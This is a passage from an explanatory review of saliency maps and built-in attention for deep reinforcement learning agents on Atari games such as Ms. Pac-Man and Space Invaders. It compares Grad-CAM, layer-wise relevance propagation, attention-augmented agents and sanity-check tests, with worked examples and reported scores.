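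Selvaraju and colleagues found that the results resembled those from covering parts of the picture and took a small fraction of the computation. But the maps are coarse because each cell of DQN's grid, once enlarged, covers a seventh of the screen's width and height. In Ms. Pac-Man, an area that size can hold several pellets and a ghost.

The averaging in step 3 may also suit games less well than photographs. A cat is evidence for "cat" anywhere in a photograph, but in Space Invaders, a bomb to the left of the cannon is a reason to go right, and a bomb to the right is a reason not to. If a filter responds to bombs, its derivatives for "go right" could be positive on one side of the screen and negative on the other. Their average would then be about zero, and the map would not show the bombs even though they determined the move.

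### Half-trained and fully trained agents

*Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata, 2019) applied Grad-CAM to A3C agents, using the logit of the chosen action as the score. It compared a Full Agent with a Half Agent that had trained for less time. In Pong, the Half Agent trained on just over 1% as many frames as the Full Agent.

| Game | Half Agent's training | Half Agent's mean score | Full Agent's training | Full Agent's mean score |
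|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 500,000 frames | 14.99 | at least 40 million frames | 21.00 |
| BeamRider | 20 million frames | 1,597.40 | at least 40 million frames | 4,659.04 |

One of the researchers played an episode of each game, and both agents then processed frames from it. This kept the choice of frames from favoring either agent, but neither agent had reached those positions through its own play.

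In Pong, the Half Agent's maps highlighted the ball while the agent moved its paddle to match it. The Full Agent had learned a routine of hitting the ball high so that it bounced off the wall and past the opponent, then retreating to the lower right corner until the next round. Weitkamp and colleagues conclude that this agent mostly waits to repeat a winning shot instead of reacting to the ball. The scores are better evidence for this than the maps, because the Full Agent won by the maximum 21 points in all 100 test episodes.

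In BeamRider, the player's ship moves along the bottom of the screen and shoots at approaching saucers. Both agents' maps highlighted two white saucers, the Full Agent's more strongly. Between two consecutive frames, the highlight on the Full Agent's map moved from the saucer straight ahead to the one on its left, and the agent chose to move left and fire. The map for the second frame also partly highlighted the path of a shot about to hit the first saucer. Weitkamp and colleagues suggest that the agent may have registered the coming hit and moved on to its next target.

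That reading is plausible, but the difference in brightness between the agents is weak evidence for it. Grad-CAM values grow with the size of the logits, and two networks can make the same choices with logits on quite different scales.

The maps also revealed both agents' habit of firing all three of the ship's torpedoes at the start, although these are meant mainly for the boss at the end of each sector. In 219 of 300 frames in which the torpedoes were still unused, the Full Agent chose an action that would fire one. The maps highlighted the torpedo icons in the corner of the screen even when it chose a different action.

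Weitkamp and colleagues acknowledge that some of their maps made little sense. In one from Pong, nearly everything was highlighted except the ball. They suggest that this could still reflect some pattern the agent uses, but it could also result from their version of Grad-CAM, which replaces the final ReLU with a function called ELU. ReLU sets negative numbers to 0, while ELU squeezes them into the range from −1 to 0. If the map is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an object that counts against the action comes out darker than the empty background around it.

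### Sharing out the score

LRP starts from the size of the output instead of its slope. If an action has a Q-value of 11, the method divides those 11 points among the units in the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the pixels. Bach and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in 2015. Its defining condition is the conservation rule, which says that the total relevance $R$ is the same in every layer:

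$$\sum_{\text{pixels } i} R_i = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \dots = Q(s,a)$$

Many ways of dividing the score satisfy this condition. Huber, Schiller and André (2019), in *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from a common one called the $z^+$ rule:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_n (a_n w_{nk})^+} R_k$$

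Here $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $k$ in the next layer, and the plus sign means that negative products count as zero. Each unit passes its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to how much each one raised the unit's activation.

A made-up network with two pixels and two hidden ReLU neurons shows the arithmetic. The first pixel belongs to a ghost and has a brightness of 1, and the second belongs to a pellet and has a brightness of 4.

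- Neuron 1 has weights of 3 and 1, so its activation is 3 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 7.
- Neuron 2 has weights of −2 and 1, so its activation is −2 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 2.
- The output counts neuron 1 once and neuron 2 twice, so the Q-value is 7 + 2 × 2 = 11.

On the way back, neuron 1 receives 7 of the 11 points and neuron 2 receives the other 4. The ghost pixel supplied 3 of neuron 1's 7 points and the pellet pixel supplied 4, so each pixel gets that many back. Only the pellet pixel pushed neuron 2 up, so it gets all 4 of that neuron's points. The ghost pixel ends with 3 points and the pellet pixel with 8, which add up to the original 11.

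The other methods give different numbers for the same network:

| Pixel | Derivative | Drop in the Q-value if the pixel goes black | LRP ($z^+$ rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| Pellet | 3 | 8 | 8 |

Blacking out the ghost pixel would raise the Q-value from 11 to 12, yet LRP assigns the pixel 3 points in favor of the action. The $z^+$ rule counts what the pixel adds to the Q-value through neuron 1 and ignores what it subtracts through neuron 2. Huber, Schiller and André consider the absence of negative numbers an advantage because the map contains no contradictory evidence. However, a bright pixel on the map may have counted against the action overall.

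The $z^+$ rule also gives no relevance to pixels with zero brightness, so a gap of black background gets none, however important it is. Beylier and colleagues avoid this by using a different rule for the step down to the pixels. It distributes relevance in proportion to the squares of the weights, regardless of brightness.

LRP needs a rule for every kind of layer, so a new network design can require deriving new rules. For the dueling network, Huber, Schiller and André divide the Q-value between the two streams in proportion to their positive contributions and colour the resulting maps separately. Without separate colours, the advantage stream could be hard to see. With a state value of 15 and an advantage of 0.05, roughly the scale of the Seaquest figures, the value stream would receive 99.7% of the relevance.

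### Keeping only the strongest contributions

Maps made with the $z^+$ rule often highlight much of the screen. To narrow them down, Huber, Schiller and André developed an argmax rule for the convolutional layers, in which each unit passes *all* its relevance to the one input that contributed most. In the example above, this rule would give the pellet pixel all 11 points and the ghost pixel none. They still use the $z^+$ rule for the last step, down to the pixels, because the maps would otherwise shrink to a few dots.

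They trained a dueling DQN agent on each of three games and compared the two rules on example frames:

| Game | $z^+$ rule | Argmax rule |
|---|---|---|
| Enduro | Cars and the edges of the road | Only the cars ahead |
| Space Invaders | Most of the aliens and all the shields | Aliens on the outline of the block |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Nearly all the objects | The area around Ms. Pac-Man |

The argmax map of Space Invaders looks convincing because it highlights the aliens on the outline, which are the ones the agent can hit. The shields are dark on this map, so Huber, Schiller and André suggest that the best strategy may not need them. But the $z^+$ map of the same frame highlights every shield. Under the argmax rule, an input that supplies 49% of a unit's activation gets nothing if another supplies 51%, so a shield could make many small contributions to the decision and still not appear on the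 map.

The contrast is even more of a problem for Ms. Pac-Man. A researcher looking at two maps of the same decision by the same network might conclude from one that the agent is overwhelmed by the whole maze and from the other that it is too short-sighted to plan.

A simpler way to narrow a map is to show only its highest values. In Space Invaders, keeping the top 42 values gave much the same picture as the argmax rule, but in Ms. Pac-Man the same cut-off removed the player's position. Cutting values also breaks the conservation rule, which the argmax rule preserves. However, Huber (2024) later found in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that argmax maps are not specific to the chosen action.

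### Cost, detail and meaning

The table compares these methods with the blur map of Greydanus and colleagues. The figures for detail assume DQN's layers, except for the blur.

| Method | Passes for one frame | What the researcher needs | Detail | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | Weights | One pixel, noisy | Would a tiny change here alter the output? |
| SmoothGrad | 20 to 50 of each | Weights | One pixel, smoother | Would a tiny change here alter the output, averaged over noisy copies? |
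| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | Weights and a convolutional layer | A seventh of the screen across | Where are the patterns that tend to raise this score? |
| LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | Weights, activations and a rule for each layer | One pixel, usually sharp | How much of the score came through here? |
| Blur | 257 forward | Outputs only | Every fifth pixel | Would the output change if this spot were harder to see? |

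Computing time hardly matters for a single picture, but it adds up over many frames. When Huber timed perturbation maps for Atari agents, a blur with a radius of one pixel took around 22 seconds per frame, or about six hours for a thousand frames. A radius of two pixels was much faster. Beylier and colleagues, who measure attention repeatedly during training, chose LRP partly because it needs fewer passes through the network.

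They also chose LRP because its maps are sharp. On their own versions of Pong, LRP assigned a larger share of its relevance to the game objects than the other methods did, while gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps each assigned more than 60% to the background. This doesn't mean that LRP is more accurate, because background fills most of the screen in Pong, and Beylier and colleagues took absolute values for the other three methods before adding up the pixels, so even faint noise accumulates there. Blurring also spreads some of an object's score onto its surroundings.

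For Ms. Pac-Man, how a map treats negative evidence may matter more than how sharp it is. A ghost in the corridor ahead should mostly *lower* the Q-value of going that way. Standard Grad-CAM removes evidence against an action, and the $z^+$ rule ignores negative contributions, so a ghost that is dark on either map may have been irrelevant or a strong reason to turn back. A gradient map that shows only absolute values also hides the direction of the ghost's effect, as does the blur map, which squares its scores.

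Other LRP rules keep the negative part. Beylier and colleagues use one such rule for simulated arm movements, though not for Atari. It doubles the positive shares and subtracts the negative ones. For neuron 2 in the example, it would give the pellet pixel 8 points and the ghost pixel −4, which still add up to the neuron's 4.

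## Building agents that show where they look

Blurring, gradients and LRP all examine a network after training. A researcher can instead build an attention layer into the network and draw the layer's weights over the screen as the agent plays, with no extra passes through the network. The resulting map may also be more trustworthy, because the weights are part of the calculation that produces the move. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent of this kind trained on 57 Atari games.

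### Keys, values and queries

The agent handles each frame as follows:

1. Two convolutional layers process the colour picture. A convolutional LSTM, a recurrent layer that keeps a separate memory for each location, then combines the result with earlier frames. This gives a grid of 27 × 20 cells with 128 numbers in each.
2. The network splits each cell's numbers into a key (8 numbers) and a value (120 numbers). The key determines how strongly the cell attracts attention, and the value is the information it passes on. This kind of value has nothing to do with the value of a state.
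3. The network adds 64 position numbers to both the key and the value. They come from a fixed spatial basis, a set of waves of different frequencies across the screen, which together identify the cell's position.
4. A second LSTM holds the agent's memory of the game so far. A small network turns its state after the previous frame into four queries of 72 numbers each, so the queries don't depend on the picture now on the screen.
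5. The network multiplies each query $q$ by every cell's key $k_{ij}$, number by number, and adds up the products. A softmax over all 540 cells turns these totals into attention weights that add up to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_{ij}}}{\sum_{i',j'} e^{q \cdot k_{i'j'}}}$$

6. For each query, the network multiplies every cell's value $v_{ij}$ by its weight and adds up the results. This weighted sum is the answer to the query:

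$$a = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} v_{ij}$$

7. The four answers go to the second LSTM, along with the queries, the previous action and the previous reward. From its output, the network computes the logits and the value of the state.

Mott and colleagues call each query-and-answer system an attention head. The grid holds 69,120 numbers before the network adds the positions, while the four answers hold only 736 in total, so the agent has to be selective.

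Each query has a "what" part, which matches a cell's content, and a "where" part, which matches its position. For example, a screen might have three cells, with a ghost on the left, a pellet in the middle and nothing on the right. In a simplified version, each key has one number for ghosts (1 or 0) and one for position (−1, 0 or 1), and each value holds the same two numbers.

With a query of (3, 0), the agent looks for a ghost anywhere. The totals are 3, 0 and 0, so the weights are about 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. The position number in the answer is −0.86, from which the agent can tell that the ghost is on the left. With a query of (0, 3), the agent looks at the right-hand side, whatever is there. The totals are −3, 0 and 3, so about 95% of the weight falls on the right-hand cell, which is empty. The ghost number in the answer is only 0.002, so the agent can tell that there is no ghost on the right.

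As the second query shows, an attention map, unlike a blur map, can be bright over an empty corridor.

The weighted sum can also lose information. If position were a single number, two ghosts at opposite ends of the screen would average to the middle. The agent uses 64 numbers, which makes such blends easier to tell apart, and its four heads can look at different things.

For Enduro, Mott and colleagues coloured the maps by whichever part of the query contributed more, "what" or "where". One head scanned the horizon using a mixture of the two, then switched to "what" as it tracked an approaching car. Another used mostly "where" and covered the road just ahead of the player.

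### Scores with and without the attention layer

Mott and colleagues compared the agent with two baselines that had a deeper convolutional network but no attention layer, one of which also had an LSTM. The table gives human-normalised scores for agents each trained on a single game.

| Agent | Median, 57 games | Mean, 57 games | Ms. Pac-Man | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without LSTM | 284.5% | 1479.5% | 195.9% | 3230.4% |
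| Baseline with LSTM | 45.0% | 1222.0% | 6.4% | 3412.5% |
| Attention agent | 407.1% | 1649.0% | 442.8% | 3668.0% |

The attention agent did very well at Ms. Pac-Man, but a network without an attention layer also scored almost twice the human reference. An attention layer therefore wasn't necessary to overcome whatever limited DQN in 2015. The baseline with an LSTM should be the closer comparison because, like the attention agent, it has a memory. But that baseline learned almost nothing at Ms. Pac-Man and several other games, so it's hard to say how much of the difference between the two agents comes from attention.

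The choice of settings may also have helped. Mott and colleagues tuned their settings on six games that included Ms. Pac-Man but not Space Invaders, while the reverse was true for DQN. When they trained a single attention network on all 57 games, it reached only 26.4% at Ms. Pac-Man and 30.4% at Space Invaders.

Mott and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the queries come from the agent's memory, which they call top-down attention. They trained two modified agents on seven games for two billion frames, about ten times as many as DQN was trained on. One agent used learned queries that stayed the same throughout play. The other had no queries and weighted each cell by the size of its key.

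| Game | Queries from memory | Fixed queries | No queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Space Invaders | 3512.8% | 1798.1% | 2395.2% |
| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1435.9% | 49.4% |

Over all seven games, the median was 541.1% with queries from memory, 274.7% with fixed queries and 274.5% with none. The means were 975.5%, 615.2% and 561.0%. Mott and colleagues count six games on which top-down attention did better, although the final scores for Enduro are level.

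Seaquest is the clear exception. Mott and colleagues suggest that its enemies appear in such a regular pattern that the agent has little need to adjust its queries. This doesn't explain why the agent with no queries also did badly. Luck in training may partly explain the results, since the same top-down design scored 28.2% at Seaquest in this experiment and 546.5% in the main one. Such variation also makes the differences on the other games less certain, though the top-down agent's two results at Ms. Pac-Man, 414.3% and 442.8%, were close.

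### Paths, trip wires and an extra fish

In Ms. Pac-Man, bands of attention ran from Ms. Pac-Man along the corridors she could take. Mott and colleagues interpret this as scanning possible routes for ghosts. They observed that when a ghost appeared on one route, the agent scanned or took another. In Space Invaders, two spots of attention moved with the cannon, one on each side. When a bomb crossed one of these "trip wires", the agent moved the other way. In Breakout, attention first spread around the ball, then narrowed to a line. When the ball crossed that line, the agent moved toward it.

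These interpretations fit what each game demands of a player, but they rest on example frames and videos, and a later survey lists them among untested claims about saliency maps. Mott and colleagues don't report how often a bomb crossed a trip wire without the agent moving, or how often the agent dodged when no bomb had crossed one. An agent that avoided any nearby bomb would look much the same.

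They compared the attention maps with blur maps of the same agent in Ms. Pac-Man. Blurring the area right around her had the largest effect on the policy, and one of the attention heads focused on that same area. The head that attended to areas further along the corridors matched the blur map for the value estimate. This supports the idea that the agent takes distant parts of the maze into account, but those parts seem to affect its estimate of how the game will go more than its next move. The baseline's value map mostly highlighted the score display.

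Mott and colleagues tested whether attended objects influence the agent's moves by adding an extra fish to the picture in Seaquest, where fish are enemies. The fish came from the left at the beginning of an episode, which never happens in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved toward it, fired and turned away. The shot couldn't destroy the fish, which existed only in the picture and not in the game. The agent then turned back and fired again.

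The agent was clearly responding to the fish instead of repeating a memorised routine. The experiment is better evidence of this than a map alone, because the experimenters changed the picture and the agent's behaviour changed with it. But it is weaker evidence that the map is accurate, since any agent that had learned to shoot fish would probably have shot this one, with or without an attention layer.

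Mott and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed the dark parts of the maps. They set every weight below a tenth of the map's highest weight to zero, rescaled the rest, and let the agents play 15 games. The Ms. Pac-Man agent kept 89% of its score (±13 percentage points), and the Space Invaders agent kept 98% (±12). The agents therefore got most of what they needed from the bright areas, although a loss of a fifth at Ms. Pac-Man would still be within the margin of error.

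### Masks that leave everything in place

Other designs change the network less. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) added a small attention module to DQN's network, right after the convolutional layers. The module gives each cell of the 7 × 7 grid a positive number and multiplies the cell's features by it. It doesn't sum the results across cells, so every cell's features stay in position. To draw the attention map, they shade the whole patch of screen that each cell covers, so the map is very coarse.

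They call this version Sparse. A second version, Dense, has cells that cover much smaller patches, so its maps are sharper. To fit into the computer's memory, Dense had to add up the features across the screen. Mott and colleagues' agent does this too, but it uses a spatial basis to preserve the positions, which Dense lacks.

*Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2021) adds two masks to an A3C agent, one for the policy and one for the value. Each mask assigns every cell a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies the cell's features by that number.

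The table shows average game scores. Nikulin and colleagues trained five PPO agents of each design, while Itaya and colleagues report the best of five training runs, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

| Source | Design | Ms. Pac-Man | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikulin and colleagues | No attention | 4,874 | 3,867 |
| Nikulin and colleagues | Sparse | 5,421 | 9,359 |
| Nikulin and colleagues | Sparse, features added up | 4,317 | 1,847 |
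| Nikulin and colleagues | Dense, features added up | 4,977 | 1,549 |
| Itaya and colleagues | No mask | 4,573 | 18,532 |
| Itaya and colleagues | Policy mask | 4,834 | 19,103 |
| Itaya and colleagues | Value mask | 4,044 | 18,537 |
| Itaya and colleagues | Both masks | 5,314 | 19,213 |

A mask doesn't seem to hurt the score, but Sparse's large gain in Space Invaders is unreliable because the standard deviation, 13,230 points, was larger than the average. Summing the features lowered the score a lot in Space Invaders and much less in Ms. Pac-Man. Nikulin and colleagues suspect that the sum discards the positions of objects. They mention Mott and colleagues' spatial basis as a possible remedy but didn't try it.

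Nikulin and colleagues describe their maps only for Breakout and Seaquest. In one Seaquest sequence, the map lit up in the bottom left corner when a few pixels of a target appeared at the edge of the screen, and the agent then turned and shot it. The agent ignored the targets near the top. For Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, they compare the maps with human gaze. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that this checks the maps against people's behaviour instead of the network's own computation.

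Itaya and colleagues report that in Ms. Pac-Man, the policy mask was bright around Ms. Pac-Man and then over some remaining pellets, which the agent went to eat. In Space Invaders, the policy mask covered the area around the cannon and the aliens that the agent then shot, but not the shields. In both games, the value mask covered nearly everything at the start of a stage. As the agent ate the pellets or shot the aliens, the mask shrank and the estimated value fell. They don't mention any ghosts that the agent attended to in Ms. Pac-Man, although they credit the mask with helping the agent deal with enemies.

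To test the policy mask, the researchers inverted it, so that a cell with a weight of 0.9 got 0.1. The average score of the agent with both masks fell from 5,314 to 194 in Ms. Pac-Man, below the 248 points of random play, and from 19,213 to 420 in Space Invaders. The drop shows that the agent depends on its mask, but not that it chooses its moves because of what is in the bright areas, since inverting the mask also strengthens features that had reached the later layers only faintly throughout training.

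Itaya and colleagues also ran their own tests in Seaquest by editing the game image. When they added a fish, both masks covered it and the agent attacked it. When they painted in a full oxygen gauge while the submarine was rising for air, the policy mask left the gauge at once, but the submarine kept rising for two more of the frames shown. It turned down only once the value mask had spread over the full gauge. They interpret the policy mask as showing what contributes to the current move, but in those two frames the agent's behaviour did not change with the mask.

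In *Action Q-Transformer* (2023), Itaya, Yamashita and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, built an agent that produces one attention map for the value and another for each possible action, so a researcher can compare the map for going left with the map for going right. On its own, the design beat Rainbow at relatively simple games such as Breakout but did worse than Rainbow at Seaquest. It beat Rainbow at Seaquest after an extra training term made it imitate an already trained Rainbow agent for the first half of training.

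### How far to trust a built-in map

The map is easiest to trust for Mott and colleagues' agent. The current picture can reach its policy only through the four weighted sums, and a cell with a weight of zero adds nothing to them. The masks in Nikulin and colleagues' Sparse agent and Itaya and colleagues' agent don't guarantee this. The layer after the mask has separate weights for each cell, which can make up for a low mask value. A large feature can also make up for it, since a feature of 100 in a cell with a mask of 0.1 has the same effect as a feature of 10 in a cell with a mask of 1. An area that is dark on either agent's map may therefore still influence the move.

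Even for Mott and colleagues' agent, the weights apply to cells in the network's grid. Neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart, but each covers a 36-pixel-wide patch of the current frame (calculated from the filter sizes and step lengths). A bright cell can therefore reflect something well outside the small square that lights up on the map.

The convolutional LSTM spreads information further. If its filters cover the neighbouring cells' memories, as is usual in such layers, information can travel one more cell at every step. At 15 decisions a second, it could cross the screen in under two seconds. In principle, the agent could learn about a distant ghost from a cell next to Ms. Pac-Man. The second LSTM retains information from earlier answers, so a ghost the agent attended to a moment ago can still affect its move after its attention has shifted elsewhere.

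Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, looked for signs of this problem in Mott and colleagues' published maps. In Space Invaders, one head's attention on the aliens was shifted toward the top left, and another's toward the bottom left. In other games, including Boxing and Crazy Climber, the agent scored well but they couldn't connect its attention to anything on the screen. They blame overlapping filters, which let several cells pick up the same object and blur its position.

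In Pham and Cangelosi's own design, the filters before the attention layer don't overlap, so each cell covers only its own patch. The filters after that layer do overlap, because this helps networks learn more efficiently. They trained the agent on 57 games and found its attention maps clear and accurately placed in all of them. It scored 944.4% and 157.2%, about as good as the 955.5% and 146.0% achieved with overlapping filters throughout. They label the higher figure in each pair the median and the lower one the mean, but these labels look swapped, since a few very high scores usually pull the mean far above the median.

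This design fixes the problem of location, but Pham and Cangelosi judged the maps by eye. A map that lines up with the aliens is easier to read but may still misrepresent how much each alien mattered to the move. Their attention layer also scales the features without summing them, so later layers can amplify whatever remains in the map's dark areas.

### Hiding the pixels themselves

A stricter approach restricts the picture before the network processes it. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes this from attention over features the network has already extracted. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes one version, in which an attention module ranks patches of the original image and the agent receives only the top few. The agent can't use the contents of the rejected patches, but they may still affect which patches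 it receives, because the ranking depends on the whole picture.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) uses object-detection software to find the objects on the screen and black out everything else. In Ms. Pac-Man, this removes the maze, so agents given the masked picture can't steer by the pixels of its walls. PPO agents scored about 5,880 points with the masked picture and 3,174 with the ordinary one. They scored about 7,188 when each type of object had its own input layer. But the software determines what to hide, so the masks don't show which of the remaining objects the agent attended to.

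In *CR-Eyes* (Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses where to look. It sees one patch of the screen at a time, picks the next from 25 positions, and remembers the last four patches. This gives an exact record of where it looked, but the restriction greatly lowered its scores. When it couldn't pause the game, the agent scored 495 points at Asterix and 20 at Seaquest, compared with DQN's 6,012 and 5,286. It also often looked in unhelpful places. In one scene from Asterix, it watched an empty part of the screen while its character was in the opposite corner.

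Recent agents often use transformers, networks built mainly from attention layers, but a transformer's attention doesn't necessarily show where on the screen the agent looks. In *Learning to Focus* (2025), a transformer agent for Atari attends to past time steps instead of screen regions. Even when a transformer attends to parts of an image, its attention weights can be hard to interpret. *VAT* (2025) found that one version of its robot controller tended to attend to irrelevant background. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), a study of simulated driving, treats attention weights only as a rough check because they are a noisy guide to what influences the output.

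## Checking that a map reflects the trained network

A saliency map might highlight the ghosts because the agent relies on them, or only because they are bright shapes on a dark background. Researchers have no correct map to compare it with, so they have to check indirectly. A natural first step is to erase what the network has learned and see whether the map changes.

### Randomising the weights

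In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. After each step, they made a new map of the same picture and compared it with the original. If the two maps are still alike, the map can't be showing what the network learned.

The maps were compared using three measures. Spearman's rank correlation shows how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels' importance. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. The third, based on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), compares the directions of edges.

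Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when layers were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation works like a gradient map but sets negative derivatives to zero at each ReLU unit on the backward pass. Its maps did not change, no matter how many layers were randomized. They have crisp outlines and look convincing, but an edge detector produces very similar pictures without using the network. Huber and colleagues note that Sixt and colleagues later found that some methods with modified propagation rules, the family that includes LRP, also fail.

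*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), an earlier version of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues, reported that random and trained networks produce similar maps. In a reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) disputed this for integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. They traced the similarity to two choices in the analysis, which ignored the signs of the values and included pixels that the method always sets to zero. With both corrected, the maps of the random and trained networks were uncorrelated. The final version of the paper reports results with and without signs. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, although the rank correlation with signs included fell to zero almost at once.

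Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures biased the test. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one may both highlight the digit. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted only that photograph for the trained network, but both photographs for the random one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to tell most methods apart.

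Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. One is that noise does well. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If a method returned fresh random noise every time, the covariance would be about zero and so would the similarity. A useless method would pass with one of the best possible scores, and speckled gradient maps benefit from the same effect.

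The other problem is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to some part of the picture, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave that part dark both before and after randomisation. Some similarity between the two maps is therefore correct, especially for Atari games, where much of the screen is plain background.

Researchers still run the test, but the result can depend on the measure. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of work by Binder and colleagues. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a classifier and found that maps from a variant of LRP were almost unchanged when measured by rank correlation (about 1.00) and HOG (about 0.99), while SSIM fell to around 0.5. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after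 full randomisation, but its brightest tenth overlapped with the original's by only 11%, about what chance would give.

Maps from trained and untrained Atari agents should look somewhat alike, because untrained networks respond to conspicuous shapes, which in these games are often the ones that matter. Guo and colleagues found that maps of untrained PPO networks already had a correlation of 0.170 with predicted human gaze, which rose to 0.320 after training.

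### What the blur map leaves out

Huber and colleagues ran the randomisation test on DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 screens from each game. They compared five perturbation methods: the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, LIME, RISE and occlusion sensitivity. Occlusion sensitivity slides a small single-colour patch across the screen and records the change in the chosen action's Q-value.

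Most of the maps clearly depended on the learned weights. LIME's maps looked suspicious by the HOG measure, but probably only because LIME divides a given screen into the same patches every time, so the edges between patches stay in the same place.

Randomising the output layer changed the blur method's maps very little, which is a more serious problem. Covering spots in black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action's Q-value, instead of the squared changes in all the outputs, made the maps depend much more on that layer.

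Some algebra suggests why. Suppose that blurring a spot changes the last hidden layer by $\Delta h$, and that the output layer multiplies this by a grid of weights $W$. The blur score is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\|W \Delta h\|^2$. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and there are $n$ actions, the expected score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, n\, \sigma^2 \|\Delta h\|^2.$$

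The map of an agent with a random output layer therefore shows roughly how much each spot disturbs the hidden layer. A trained output layer can easily give a similar map, because large disturbances tend to change at least one output a lot. The change in a single action's output, however, is $w_a \cdot \Delta h$, where $w_a$ holds that action's weights. It can be positive, negative or zero for the same size of disturbance, so new weights give a new pattern.

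This matters for Ms. Pac-Man because the output layer turns the network's internal state into a preference among moves. A bright ghost on a blur map shows that the ghost affected that internal state, but is weaker evidence that it affected the choice of direction. Huber and colleagues tested only DQN, so the problem may be smaller for the A3C and PPO agents in other studies. Those studies use the same formula, however.

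### Deleting and inserting the brightest pixels

A map can depend on the weights and still rank the wrong regions highest. A deletion test covers the pixels a few at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the agent's output. An insertion test starts from a fully covered screen and uncovers the pixels in the same order. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test.

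Huber and colleagues used only insertion, because they considered deletion too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps. Each step uncovered 84 pixels, about 1.2% of the screen. They plotted the network's output after each step and used the area under the curve as the score, so a higher score is better. They ran the test with the screen covered in black and again with it covered in random noise. In both cases they measured the Q-value, which mostly reflects the state's value, and the advantage, which they estimated as the Q-value minus the average Q-value over all actions.

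Each cell of the table shows the best method and its mean score, with the score of a random map in brackets. Scores are comparable only within a cell.

| Game | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Occlusion 3.08 (0.53) | SARFA 1.70 (0.06) | RISE 1.10 (0.85) | RISE −0.01 (−0.22) |
| Space Invaders | LIME 1.11 (0.56) | SARFA 0.59 (0.13) | RISE −0.39 (−1.10) | LIME 0.87 (0.89) |
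| Frostbite | Occlusion 5.65 (0.51) | SARFA 1.22 (0.16) | RISE 0.92 (0.88) | Blur 0.38 (0.40) |
| Breakout | LIME 7.48 (2.13) | LIME 0.71 (0.07) | LIME −0.48 (−2.21) | RISE 0.85 (−0.76) |

When the covering was black, SARFA was the best method for finding what supported the chosen move in every game except Breakout. Occlusion did well on the Q-value. When the covering was noise, several of the best methods barely beat a random map, and in two cases the random map did best.

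Much of this depended on whether the map and the test covered pixels the same way. The occlusion maps in the table used black patches. When Huber and colleagues switched to grey patches, the Q-value score for Ms. Pac-Man rose from 0.54 to 2.98 in the noise test but fell from 3.08 to 0.32 in the black test, below the random map's score. The agents also sometimes gave a fully covered screen a higher value than the real one.

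The blur method did poorly in Ms. Pac-Man. With a black covering, it scored 0.66 for the Q-value and 0.15 for the advantage, against 0.53 and 0.06 for a random map. With noise, its Q-value score of 0.75 was below the random map's 0.85. Its settings may have lowered its scores. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations of settings across the methods but kept only those that made a map in three seconds or less. This ruled out a smaller blur that did better in tuning but took nearly six seconds.

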